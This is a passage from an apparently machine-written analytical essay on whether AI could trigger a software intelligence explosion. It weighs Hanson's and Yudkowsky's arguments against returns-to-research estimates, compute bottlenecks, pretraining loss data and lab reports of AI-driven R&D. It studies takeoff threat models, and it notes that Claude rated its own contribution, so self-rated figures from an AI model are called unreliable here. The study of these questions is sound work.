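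Economists had already documented the same pattern of steady progress from rising inputs in other fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. In their best-known case, Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips fell by about 7% a year as a result. Bloom and colleagues also found declines in farming and medicine, and in the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

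This is the best evidence for Hanson's general claim, since ideas did get harder to find almost everywhere that Bloom and colleagues looked. But the same case shows that diminishing returns may matter little. The research workforce grew 18-fold, which is just over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, making chips more than a million times denser. The importance of diminishing returns depends on how much additional effort each further doubling requires. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that researchers often express this for AI software as a returns parameter, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs.

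Hanson's objection would be much stronger if the inputs stopped growing so fast. Anthropic was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year in late 2026. Three more years of fourfold growth would take that to about $2.5 trillion, roughly the annual output of Italy. Its spending has also grown faster than the supply of new chips, so it must have been getting a larger share of them, and companies cannot all increase their share at once. Unless AI brings in vastly more revenue, growth in computing power will probably slow within a few years.

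Text may run short as well. Much of the past gain in efficiency came from better training data, and the easy part was collecting more of the web and discarding the worst of it. Patel and Han noted that there is no second internet to collect and that developers can filter a fixed collection only so far. Further gains may then depend on text that models write themselves. Patel and Han had no particular reason to think this would fail, but they had not tested it. They also suspected that filtering helps large models less than the small ones in their experiments, because a large model can also learn from mediocre text.

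### The fall in loss since early 2026

OpenAI provided the most surprising new evidence on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most AI methods use the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so tracking predictors is the key to understanding progress. He wanted developers to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss.

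The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Across these three models, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70.

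The decline accelerated in early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to Pachocki's next range in about half a year. By contrast, scaling laws suggest that loss should fall by slightly less each year if computing power grows by the same factor every year.

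One possible explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thought this should be the default assumption and criticised METR's report for leaving it out. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026, when its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. It could then apply all the improvements its researchers had found in the meantime and use much larger computers than its last successful run had needed.

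The record fits this story well. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. Text prediction began improving again with GPT-5.3.

A crude calculation also suggests that the slow years were the stranger ones. With the 2020 exponent of 0.05, cutting the loss from 0.91 by 0.022 takes about 1.6 times as much computing power, but OpenAI was increasing its spending on computing much faster. For the loss to fall from 0.99 to 0.76, as it did over about four years, computing power would have had to grow three to four times a year, which is close to the actual growth in spending. The exponent may be quite different for OpenAI's code, and the calculation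 ignores improvements in methods. But it shows that an ordinary scaling law could account for the total decline without any new cause in 2026.

Part of the acceleration could also be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. The change was too early to explain a break in 2026, but it could have distorted the earlier trend. The philosopher Toby Ord worried about the shape of the graph and about the use of code, since developers have trained recent models more heavily on code. OpenAI acknowledged that its test sample was small. Mowshowitz doubted that the shape was an artefact, and Ivanov found that his own results changed little whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text.

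The explanation that would matter most for the debate is that AI had begun to speed up the research behind pretraining. AI systems were doing a growing share of research work by 2026, and Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027. The timing alone is weak evidence for this explanation. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people credited AI coding assistants for the second speed-up, but nobody had credited them for the first, when they were much worse. He suggested that both companies had sped up by adopting large-scale reinforcement learning, one later than the other. If so, a sudden acceleration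 at one company can be a one-time gain that does not lead to further acceleration.

OpenAI's chart cannot settle the question because it plots loss against time. Raschka wanted to see the same models' loss plotted against training compute, much as Yudkowsky asked in 2008 for improvement to be compared with the effort put in. If the 2026 models lie further along the old curve, OpenAI's gains came from using more compute, with the usual returns. If they lie well below it, methods improved a great deal in a short time, and it would be important to know who or what improved them.

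The acceleration refutes one popular version of the objection, that pretraining had run out of easy gains. Many people believed this by 2025, and the slow decline in OpenAI's loss would have seemed to confirm it. But the slow decline was temporary, so a few years of disappointing progress are poor evidence that a method is exhausted. The acceleration does not refute the more general claim that each further gain takes more resources than the last, because nobody has shown that OpenAI got more from each additional unit of computing power.

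Figures from 2027 should make it easier to tell which explanation is right. A company that was only catching up will run out of saved-up improvements and larger computers, and its loss should soon fall more slowly again. If loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate while computing power grows only about threefold a year, better methods must be offsetting the diminishing returns, and research by AI would be their most likely source.

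## Is AI that improves AI different from ordinary research?

AI companies have so far offset diminishing returns partly by hiring more researchers. If AI systems could do the research themselves, each improvement in AI would also enlarge the research workforce. Yudkowsky thought this would be unlike anything that came before. Hanson pointed out that people had long used tools to improve their tools, and that this had rarely changed the world's growth rate.

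### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson's imaginary company UberTool relies on a feedback loop that needs no AI. He said that one type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. Sometimes A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. If the cycle is short and the help is strong, all three may improve quickly for a while, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. He thought that such storms usually ended soon, and that no more than three in human history had been large and long enough to change world growth rates substantially.

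Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need an innovation on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry. If it had one, he saw no reason to expect a smaller effect than those had. He added that he would distrust a company with this plan if it talked about return on investment, because people who believed in the plan would not do so.

The next day Hanson offered the real case of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help their makers build better ones. Engelbart then led a skilled team that did so for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, videoconferencing, email and hypertext, the linked text on which the web relies. Engelbart had understood before almost anyone else that computer tools were unusually useful for improving one another, and he knew in some detail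 what they would look like.

Engelbart's team never came close to dominating anything, and it dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. As far as Hanson could tell, its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. He doubted that a few more insights, or even a trip through time to see a modern computer, would have helped. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson's hypothetical company, UberTool, would keep its main improvements secret and so cut itself off from such a community.

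Engelbart's team ran out of money, so its record is an imperfect test of how far its method could have gone. Hanson could reply that a team with visibly exploding productivity would have found another sponsor. The case does show that people who use their own tools to build better ones, in a tight feedback loop they understand well, can produce excellent inventions without speeding up much.

### Why Yudkowsky expected a stronger loop

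Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. In a comment, he described a factor he called recursivity, which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for its further work or changes the competitor's own structure. He thought recursivity, along with the tendency of early wins to help bring later ones, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. He later wrote a post on the case titled "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive".

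This rested on his point that scientists had never used a discovery to redesign the brain that made it. Even the first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, did not come to reason by it. Natural selection had likewise produced enormously complicated animals while its own rules stayed simple and hardly changed. An AI able to rewrite all of its own code, however, could also change the part that did the improving.

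The computer mouse is an example of a weak feedback loop. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of their time moving text around a screen. A tool that made this instantaneous would speed up the whole job by only 11%, and improving the tool further would not help, because the other nine-tenths of the work would still depend on the researcher's unimproved brain.

Hanson replied that the argument depended on which innovations counted as improving the process of discovery itself. He also did not see why AIs should gain more from their earlier successes than human teams with tools do. His first point was good, because Yudkowsky's distinction is hard to apply to a language model, which helps to build its successor without rewriting itself. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, accept that earlier technologies had feedback loops too,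 since better chips run better software for designing chips. They suggest that the difference is the share of the work AI would do in producing its next generation. This is a difference of degree, so a mathematical model can represent it with a number.

### A model of the feedback loop

Economists describe research with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Applied to AI, it becomes

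dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ

where A is software efficiency, meaning how much useful work a given chip can do, and R is the amount of research going on. (A constant that sets the units is left out.) The exponent λ allows for researchers getting in one another's way. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, and the percentage growth achieved by a team of fixed size falls over time.

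When people do the research, R depends on how many of them there are, and better software does not create any more. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A allows those chips to run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives

dA/dt = A^(φ + λ)

and dividing by A shows that the growth rate is proportional to A^(φ + λ − 1). Growth therefore accelerates if φ + λ is above 1. As long as φ is below 1, this is the same as saying that r, the returns parameter, is above 1, where

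r = λ/(1 − φ)

Each time cumulative research doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. If r is above 1, doubling research more than doubles the AI workforce, so the next doubling takes less time. This acceleration, which requires no new chips, is called a software intelligence explosion.

The table compares three values of φ + λ, which equals r if φ is zero. It assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

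| φ + λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the 11th doubling | Time for the first ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 24 months | 10 years |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 6 weeks | just under 3 years |

Ten doublings are a thousandfold improvement. In the bottom row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that the formula gives infinite efficiency in a little under four years. Nobody expects that, because software must eventually reach the limits of what a chip can do.

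The model supports Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement should either die out or explode, since steady growth requires r to be exactly 1. But when r is close to 1, either outcome may take years to become obvious. After two doublings, about a year in, the slow and fast cases in the table would still look fairly similar.

Engelbart's problem fits into the same formula. If a 10% improvement in tools raises research input by only about 1%, because people still do most of the work, then R is proportional to A^0.1 and growth accelerates only if r is above 10. A loop can fail either because new ideas are too hard to find or because the improved product contributes too little to the research. Full automation would remove the second obstacle, and whether growth accelerates would then depend on r.

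### Estimates of r

Researchers have to estimate r from periods in which people did nearly all the research. If efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy imply an r of about 0.32, and Epoch AI's own replication gave 0.25. With values this low, growth would slow even if the research workforce expanded in step with technology. This is consistent with Hanson's claim that most storms of mutual improvement run out.

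Software seems to have higher returns. The best data in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) come from computer chess. Whenever developers change Stockfish, a leading free chess program, they measure how much its playing strength improves. The paper converts these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measures research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. It estimates r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be just above 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho warned that they could not correct for the effect of progress on research input, such as developers working harder when progress is good.

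For other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of progress for each field, in effect a single data point. The 90% range was 0.46 to 3.67 for reinforcement learning and 0.25 to 3.10 for linear programming, a common method for planning and scheduling. The whole range was above 1 only for SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) added an estimate for language models, using the number of published papers as a measure of research. The table gives these results and a more recent estimate from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), based mainly on the falling cost of running AI models. The ranges cover 90% or 95% of the probability, depending on the study.

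| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.32 | not given |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models, by papers published | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Tadepalli also compares estimates from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson divided rates of progress in several fields by the growth of research inputs and put r between 1 and 4. Later that year, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimated r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviewed the earlier evidence and concluded that a software explosion was plausible but unproven, and that people should prepare for it.

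The estimate for language models is the most relevant of these and also the highest, but it relies on counting papers about language, which leaves out work from other fields. For example, language models use "residual connections", a way of passing information around a network's layers that owes a lot to research on images. If the omitted research grew at a different rate from the research that Ho and Whitfill counted, the estimate of r is wrong.

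Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another method, using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Each year, its staff grew about 2.3-fold and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while language models' efficiency tripled. Weighting computing at two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending, gives an r of about 0.96, half the estimate from papers. This method leaves out university research, which has probably grown more slowly, so the true value may be higher.

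Chan and colleagues point out that estimates of r may also be too high because computing power was growing so fast at the time. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would gain much less from another advance like the Transformer. But most estimates ignore improvements made after pretraining, which have lately been very large. Existing estimates also mostly measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the number of AIs doing research depends on how efficiently developers can run them.

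This evidence puts r within about a factor of two of 1, but nobody can yet say whether it is above or below 1. That would surprise anyone who shared Hanson's confidence in 2008. AI software may already be past the threshold, though the economy as a whole is far from it.

### How fast an explosion would be

Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, worked out what the higher estimates would imply, starting with the size of the automated workforce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do research that would take a person a day. That works out to 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, they put the number at 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people that such companies employ. This assumes that an AI as good as a top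 researcher would cost no more to run than current models.

They then averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and 1 − φ = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at the original pace would take about five weeks.

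A λ above 1 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress, whereas economists normally assume that researchers duplicate some of one another's work. But lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same only lengthens the 17 months to about 23.

The value of r matters far more. At Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07, again with λ at 1, the same calculation gives more than seven years for the pace to increase tenfold. Efficiency would have to double about 51 times in that time, an improvement of 15 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software could improve by only 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits, so it would probably reach them before the pace had increased tenfold. This would count as an explosion under the formal definition but would look much more like the steady growth Hanson expected.

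### Work that AI cannot yet do

These calculations assume that AI can do all the research and that enough mediocre AI researchers are as good as one brilliant one. Tadepalli objects to the second assumption because the usual formula implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is false, a company cannot get an explosion just by running more copies of a model that lacks some necessary ability.

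Tadepalli's model separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. Tasks depend on one another, so the ones that only people can do limit overall progress. If AI does 90% of the tasks and nothing can make up for a shortage in the other 10%, even unlimited AI labour makes research at most ten times as productive. The limit is higher if extra work on some tasks can partly make up for too little on others. It is about 370 times at the degree of substitution Tadepalli considers most likely.

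An explosion then needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. Tadepalli estimated the growth in capability from METR's time horizons by assuming that research tasks vary in length much as METR's test tasks do. On that assumption, each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that still needed people. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, though the range is 0.60 to 8.22.

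Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence. Tadepalli cautions that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, and knowing its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

The finding that capability is unlikely to be the bottleneck seems less secure than it would appear from those figures. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, which researchers don't have when choosing a question that deserves a year's work. That choice may also be difficult for reasons that have little to do with how long it takes. Chan and colleagues note that there are no good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate. GPT-6, the best model of September 2026, still failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that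 the company's experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

### Scarce chips for experiments

Even if AI could do every research task, it would still have to test its ideas, and testing uses the same chips that developers need for everything else. Suppose a company replaced its 2,000 researchers with 20 million AIs. If the stock of chips for experiments did not change, each AI would have one ten-thousandth of the computing power that each researcher had. The AIs could choose better experiments and design them more carefully, but it is unclear how far that would make up for having less computing power each.

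Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out how an economist might put a limit on this. Let K be computing power for experiments and L be research labour, and set both to 1 today. If they contribute equally, the standard formula for combining them is

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, each input is of limited use without the other. As L grows without limit, L^ρ falls to zero and R approaches 2^(−1/ρ). If ρ is −0.2, R can rise to 2^5 = 32, which matches Forethought's figure of about 30. If ρ is −1, R can reach only 2. Models of AI-driven growth often use values from −1 to −0.5, based on how well machines have replaced workers in the past, and these would limit the speed-up to between two and four times.

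So the strength of this bottleneck depends heavily on a number that nobody knows. A thirtyfold increase would still fit a year's progress into 12 days, while a doubling would fit it into six months. Critics also question whether today's balance of people and chips is a sensible starting point. The same formula implies that a laboratory with today's chips but only one researcher could never become more than about 30 times as productive by adding researchers.

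In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their estimates ranged from easy substitution to almost none. The estimate of almost none came from assuming that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

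More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. If small experiments remain informative, better software would ease the shortage of computing power that it creates. But if researchers must test each idea at close to full scale, the computing power their experiments need grows as fast as the savings. Scaling laws show that researchers can often extrapolate from small models to large ones. A small test of the Transformer, though, would have shown only a fraction of its eventual benefit.

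Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which more labour always adds something but computing power has two-thirds of the weight. If only labour grows, the effective value of r is a third of the original estimate. That lowers the figure for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and puts all their estimates below 1. If the data supported it, this objection would rule out a software intelligence explosion more clearly than any other.

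Ho and Whitfill want researchers to settle the question by experiment. Their proposals include giving different researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much each discovers, and checking how well improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones. They admit that the most informative tests would need as much computing power as a leading model, which few organisations could provide.

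### The time it takes to train a successor

The formula also treats improvement as continuous, but a better AI can't start work until its developer has built it, and training runs can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time taken by each cycle of improvement the "generation time" and argues that researchers have neglected it.

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, gave a simple example of why it matters whether AI improves AI. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then thinks twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so speed becomes infinite. This happens only because each round is shorter than the last. Ord proves that if rounds cannot get shorter than some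 minimum, capability never becomes infinite in finite time, no matter how much each round adds.

Progress can be fast even with a minimum generation time. If each generation takes three months, a developer can build four successors a year. Capability then grows 16-fold a year if each model is twice as capable as the last, and 10,000-fold if each is ten times as capable. Developers can also improve a model between training runs, with more reinforcement learning or better software tools around it, though Ord expects the fastest loops of this kind to soon stop producing gains.

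Ord finds it particularly plausible that progress will accelerate as AI takes over from people and generation times fall. Once generation times reach their minimum, progress would settle at a much faster but steady exponential rate, then level off as AI approaches some limit. A minimum generation time could therefore produce the steady takeoff that Yudkowsky thought unlikely, if each generation improves by about the same percentage.

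Ord also doubts that anyone can predict how an explosion will go by measuring r. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on the entire future relationship between capability and progress, which no finite set of data can cover. Most estimates of r are also close to the threshold, where small measurement errors lead to completely different forecasts. The first problem is less serious in practice, because a takeoff could be dangerous without approaching infinity. Ord notes that just speeding up human research tenfold would bring a decade of progress every year.

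### What becomes of Hanson's argument

The model includes the part of Hanson's argument that economists had tested most. It assumes that ideas get harder to find, allows a neglected input to hold back all the others, and requires no special theory of intelligence. Under these assumptions, most feedback loops die out, as Engelbart's did, and a loop among AI researchers would too if r were below 1.

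But Hanson also treated the usual behaviour of feedback loops as strong evidence about this one, which the model does not support. In the model, the outcome depends on r, the need for experiments and the share of research that AI can do, and the estimates so far are consistent with either result. Yudkowsky's distinction between improving a tool and improving the toolmaker also holds up, because it corresponds to the difference between an input that grows with the software and one that does not. He was wrong to suggest that this difference was nearly enough by itself for a fast takeoff, because a fully automated loop can still fizzle out.

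Hanson's claim about locality is harder to test this way, since the formula doesn't include competing projects. Researchers have mostly estimated r from whole fields, in which thousands of people read one another's work. When Ho and Whitfill studied OpenAI alone, a main concern was that it had benefited from research done elsewhere. Hanson made much the same point about Engelbart. A project that kept its discoveries secret could still read what others published, but it would lose the improvements outsiders would have made to its own work.

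Engelbart had a small team, so the thousands of small insights he needed had to come from people he did not employ. A company that could run 20 million capable AI researchers might supply most of those insights itself, and test and improve its tools on a larger scale than any outside community could. But if those AIs all think alike, they may share blind spots that a varied community would not have.

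Faster progress would also make a given delay matter more. If two companies follow the same path three months apart, and progress is ten times faster than today, the second company trails by two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Ord expects this to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Hanson would have to answer that the delay itself shrinks, because the leader's discoveries also reach its rivals faster.

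## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

In Jones's formula, the feedback loop is strongest when AI does all the research. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the new code at Anthropic and Google, but people still chose what to work on and judged the results. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up.

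### From code to progress

Claims about automation often confuse four quantities:

- The share of code that AI writes.
- The share of research tasks that AI leads while people only supervise.
- The gain in researchers' output, or how much more they get done with AI than without it.
- The gain in the rate of AI progress, or how much faster models improve.

The rate of AI progress matters most for takeoff and is the hardest to measure. The share of code written by AI is easier to measure, but it can be very high even when progress has hardly sped up.

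Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives one reason. If AI takes over a share p of a job and does that part s times as fast as a person, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

When p is 90%, the factor can never exceed 10, because the remaining tenth of the job takes as long as before. The gain is smaller if the AI needs time to work or people have to check what it did. It is much smaller if AI does 90% of the coding and coding is only part of the job. Suppose a researcher's week consists of 16 hours of coding and 24 hours of reading, planning and interpreting results (an invented split):

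| What AI does | Hours needed for the same work | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of everything, instantly | 4 | 10 times |
| 90% of everything, ten times as fast as a person | 7.6 | 5.3 times |
| 90% of the coding, instantly | 25.6 | 1.6 times |
| 90% of the coding, but checking it takes a quarter of the time saved | 29.2 | 1.4 times |

The calculation assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they don't. In mid-2026 Anthropic reported that its engineers' code output had risen eightfold. Kwa, a researcher at METR, built a model to estimate what this implied for their productivity. A commenter on his post pointed out that if engineers had spent half their time on coding, and each idea still needed the same amount of code, even instant coding could only double their output, because they would run out of time for everything else. The eightfold rise therefore means that they were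 using much more code for each idea.

Some of that code is probably valuable, because it lets people run tests and experiments they would once have skipped. But a post on Redwood Research's blog argued that AI also makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. Its author guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive.

Standard tests of AI systems have a similar weakness. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these tests cover software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as deciding which ideas to pursue. A high score also may not translate into productivity in a real workplace. The paper proposes more than a dozen other measures, including how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, and how much of its research budget goes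 to capital. If AI were replacing researchers, spending would probably shift from salaries to chips. The paper recommends using several measures together, since each can mislead.

Developers publish few of these figures. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the evidence on automation came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

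### What the developers report

In a securities filing reported by Infobae in October 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The 90% presumably includes programs that Claude wrote but an engineer planned in detail and checked line by line.

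Anthropic tried to measure research more directly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, chat messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then rated the level of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

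By this method, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator on more than 90%.

There is reason for caution, because a company's model was rating its own importance. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. A lenient rater would probably have inflated the February figure too, so the rise is more convincing than the level. But the rise may exaggerate how much Claude improved. If Claude was already collaborating on many tasks, a moderate improvement could have moved a lot of them from collaborating to leading within a few months. The tasks that Claude took over first may also not have been the ones that limited progress.

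Google DeepMind reached a very different conclusion in October, when its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components of the work. Decrypt reported that month that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

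That leaves about 12% of code changes that AI handled without such help, while Claude led 26% of the work at Anthropic. The two percentages are hard to compare because Google counted code changes while Anthropic rated kinds of task, and Anthropic's 26% includes work that people supervised.

Google's history shows that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of progress. The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and later 75%, with people reviewing it. Despite this increase, Google found no significant acceleration.

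On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He meant that AI was helping researchers to design, train and debug its successors. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. But Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process could run by itself.

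The October report deserves more weight than Kavukcuoglu's statement because it was based on measurements, while he was giving a judgement in an interview. The two may also be compatible. METR (2026) observed in July that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from a model's abilities to the development of better models, while others reserve the term for strong feedback. A company can have plenty of weak feedback without progressing noticeably faster.

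OpenAI's position was somewhere in between. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, and many felt that AI was meaningfully accelerating their work. But OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

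### Trials with experienced programmers

None of these reports compares what people did with AI to what the same people would have done without it. METR made such a comparison in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers recorded how long each task took. They were slower with AI, which surprised many people.

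In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools, 10 programmers from the original group and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these results in February:

| Trial and group | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original group | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, 10 of the original group | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
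| From August 2025, new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither result from the second trial is statistically distinguishable from no effect, and METR thought both probably underestimated the speedup. By then many programmers were unwilling to do half their work without AI, so the trial lost those who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any single task had taken.

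The first trial is good evidence that AI tools of early 2025 did not help experts working on software they knew well. The second suggests that this had changed within a year, but it cannot show by how much. Both trials measured programming on open-source projects and ended before the models of mid-2026 arrived. The 19% slowdown is poor evidence about current research because the tools tested are long out of date.

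### Do faster researchers mean faster progress?

Surveys seem easier to run than trials. In its August 2025 study, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 about how AI was changing their work. In a later survey of 130 employees, staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Anthropic thought this estimate was probably too high, according to the news site tokenfeed.

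METR found in its first trial that people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them, so it gave little weight to Anthropic's survey when it reviewed one of the company's risk reports in May 2026. It also criticised the survey's small sample, its wording and the lack of detail in its questions.

Even if the fourfold figure were right, AI would not be progressing four times as fast, because researchers would still be short of chips for experiments. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it had observed, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disagreed strongly. It guessed that making researchers work about five times as fast would be enough to double progress, and suggested that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implied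 about eight times.

These assumptions matter a great deal. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, a real fourfold gain would speed up progress by these factors:

| Gain in researchers' speed needed to double progress | Speed-up in progress from a fourfold gain |
|---|---|
| 5 times (Redwood Research) | 1.8 times |
| 8 times (AI Futures Project) | 1.6 times |
| 40 times (Anthropic) | 1.3 times |

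A survey therefore cannot settle how much AI has sped up AI research, even if everyone answers honestly. A better approach is to look at how fast the models are improving and then try to work out why.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

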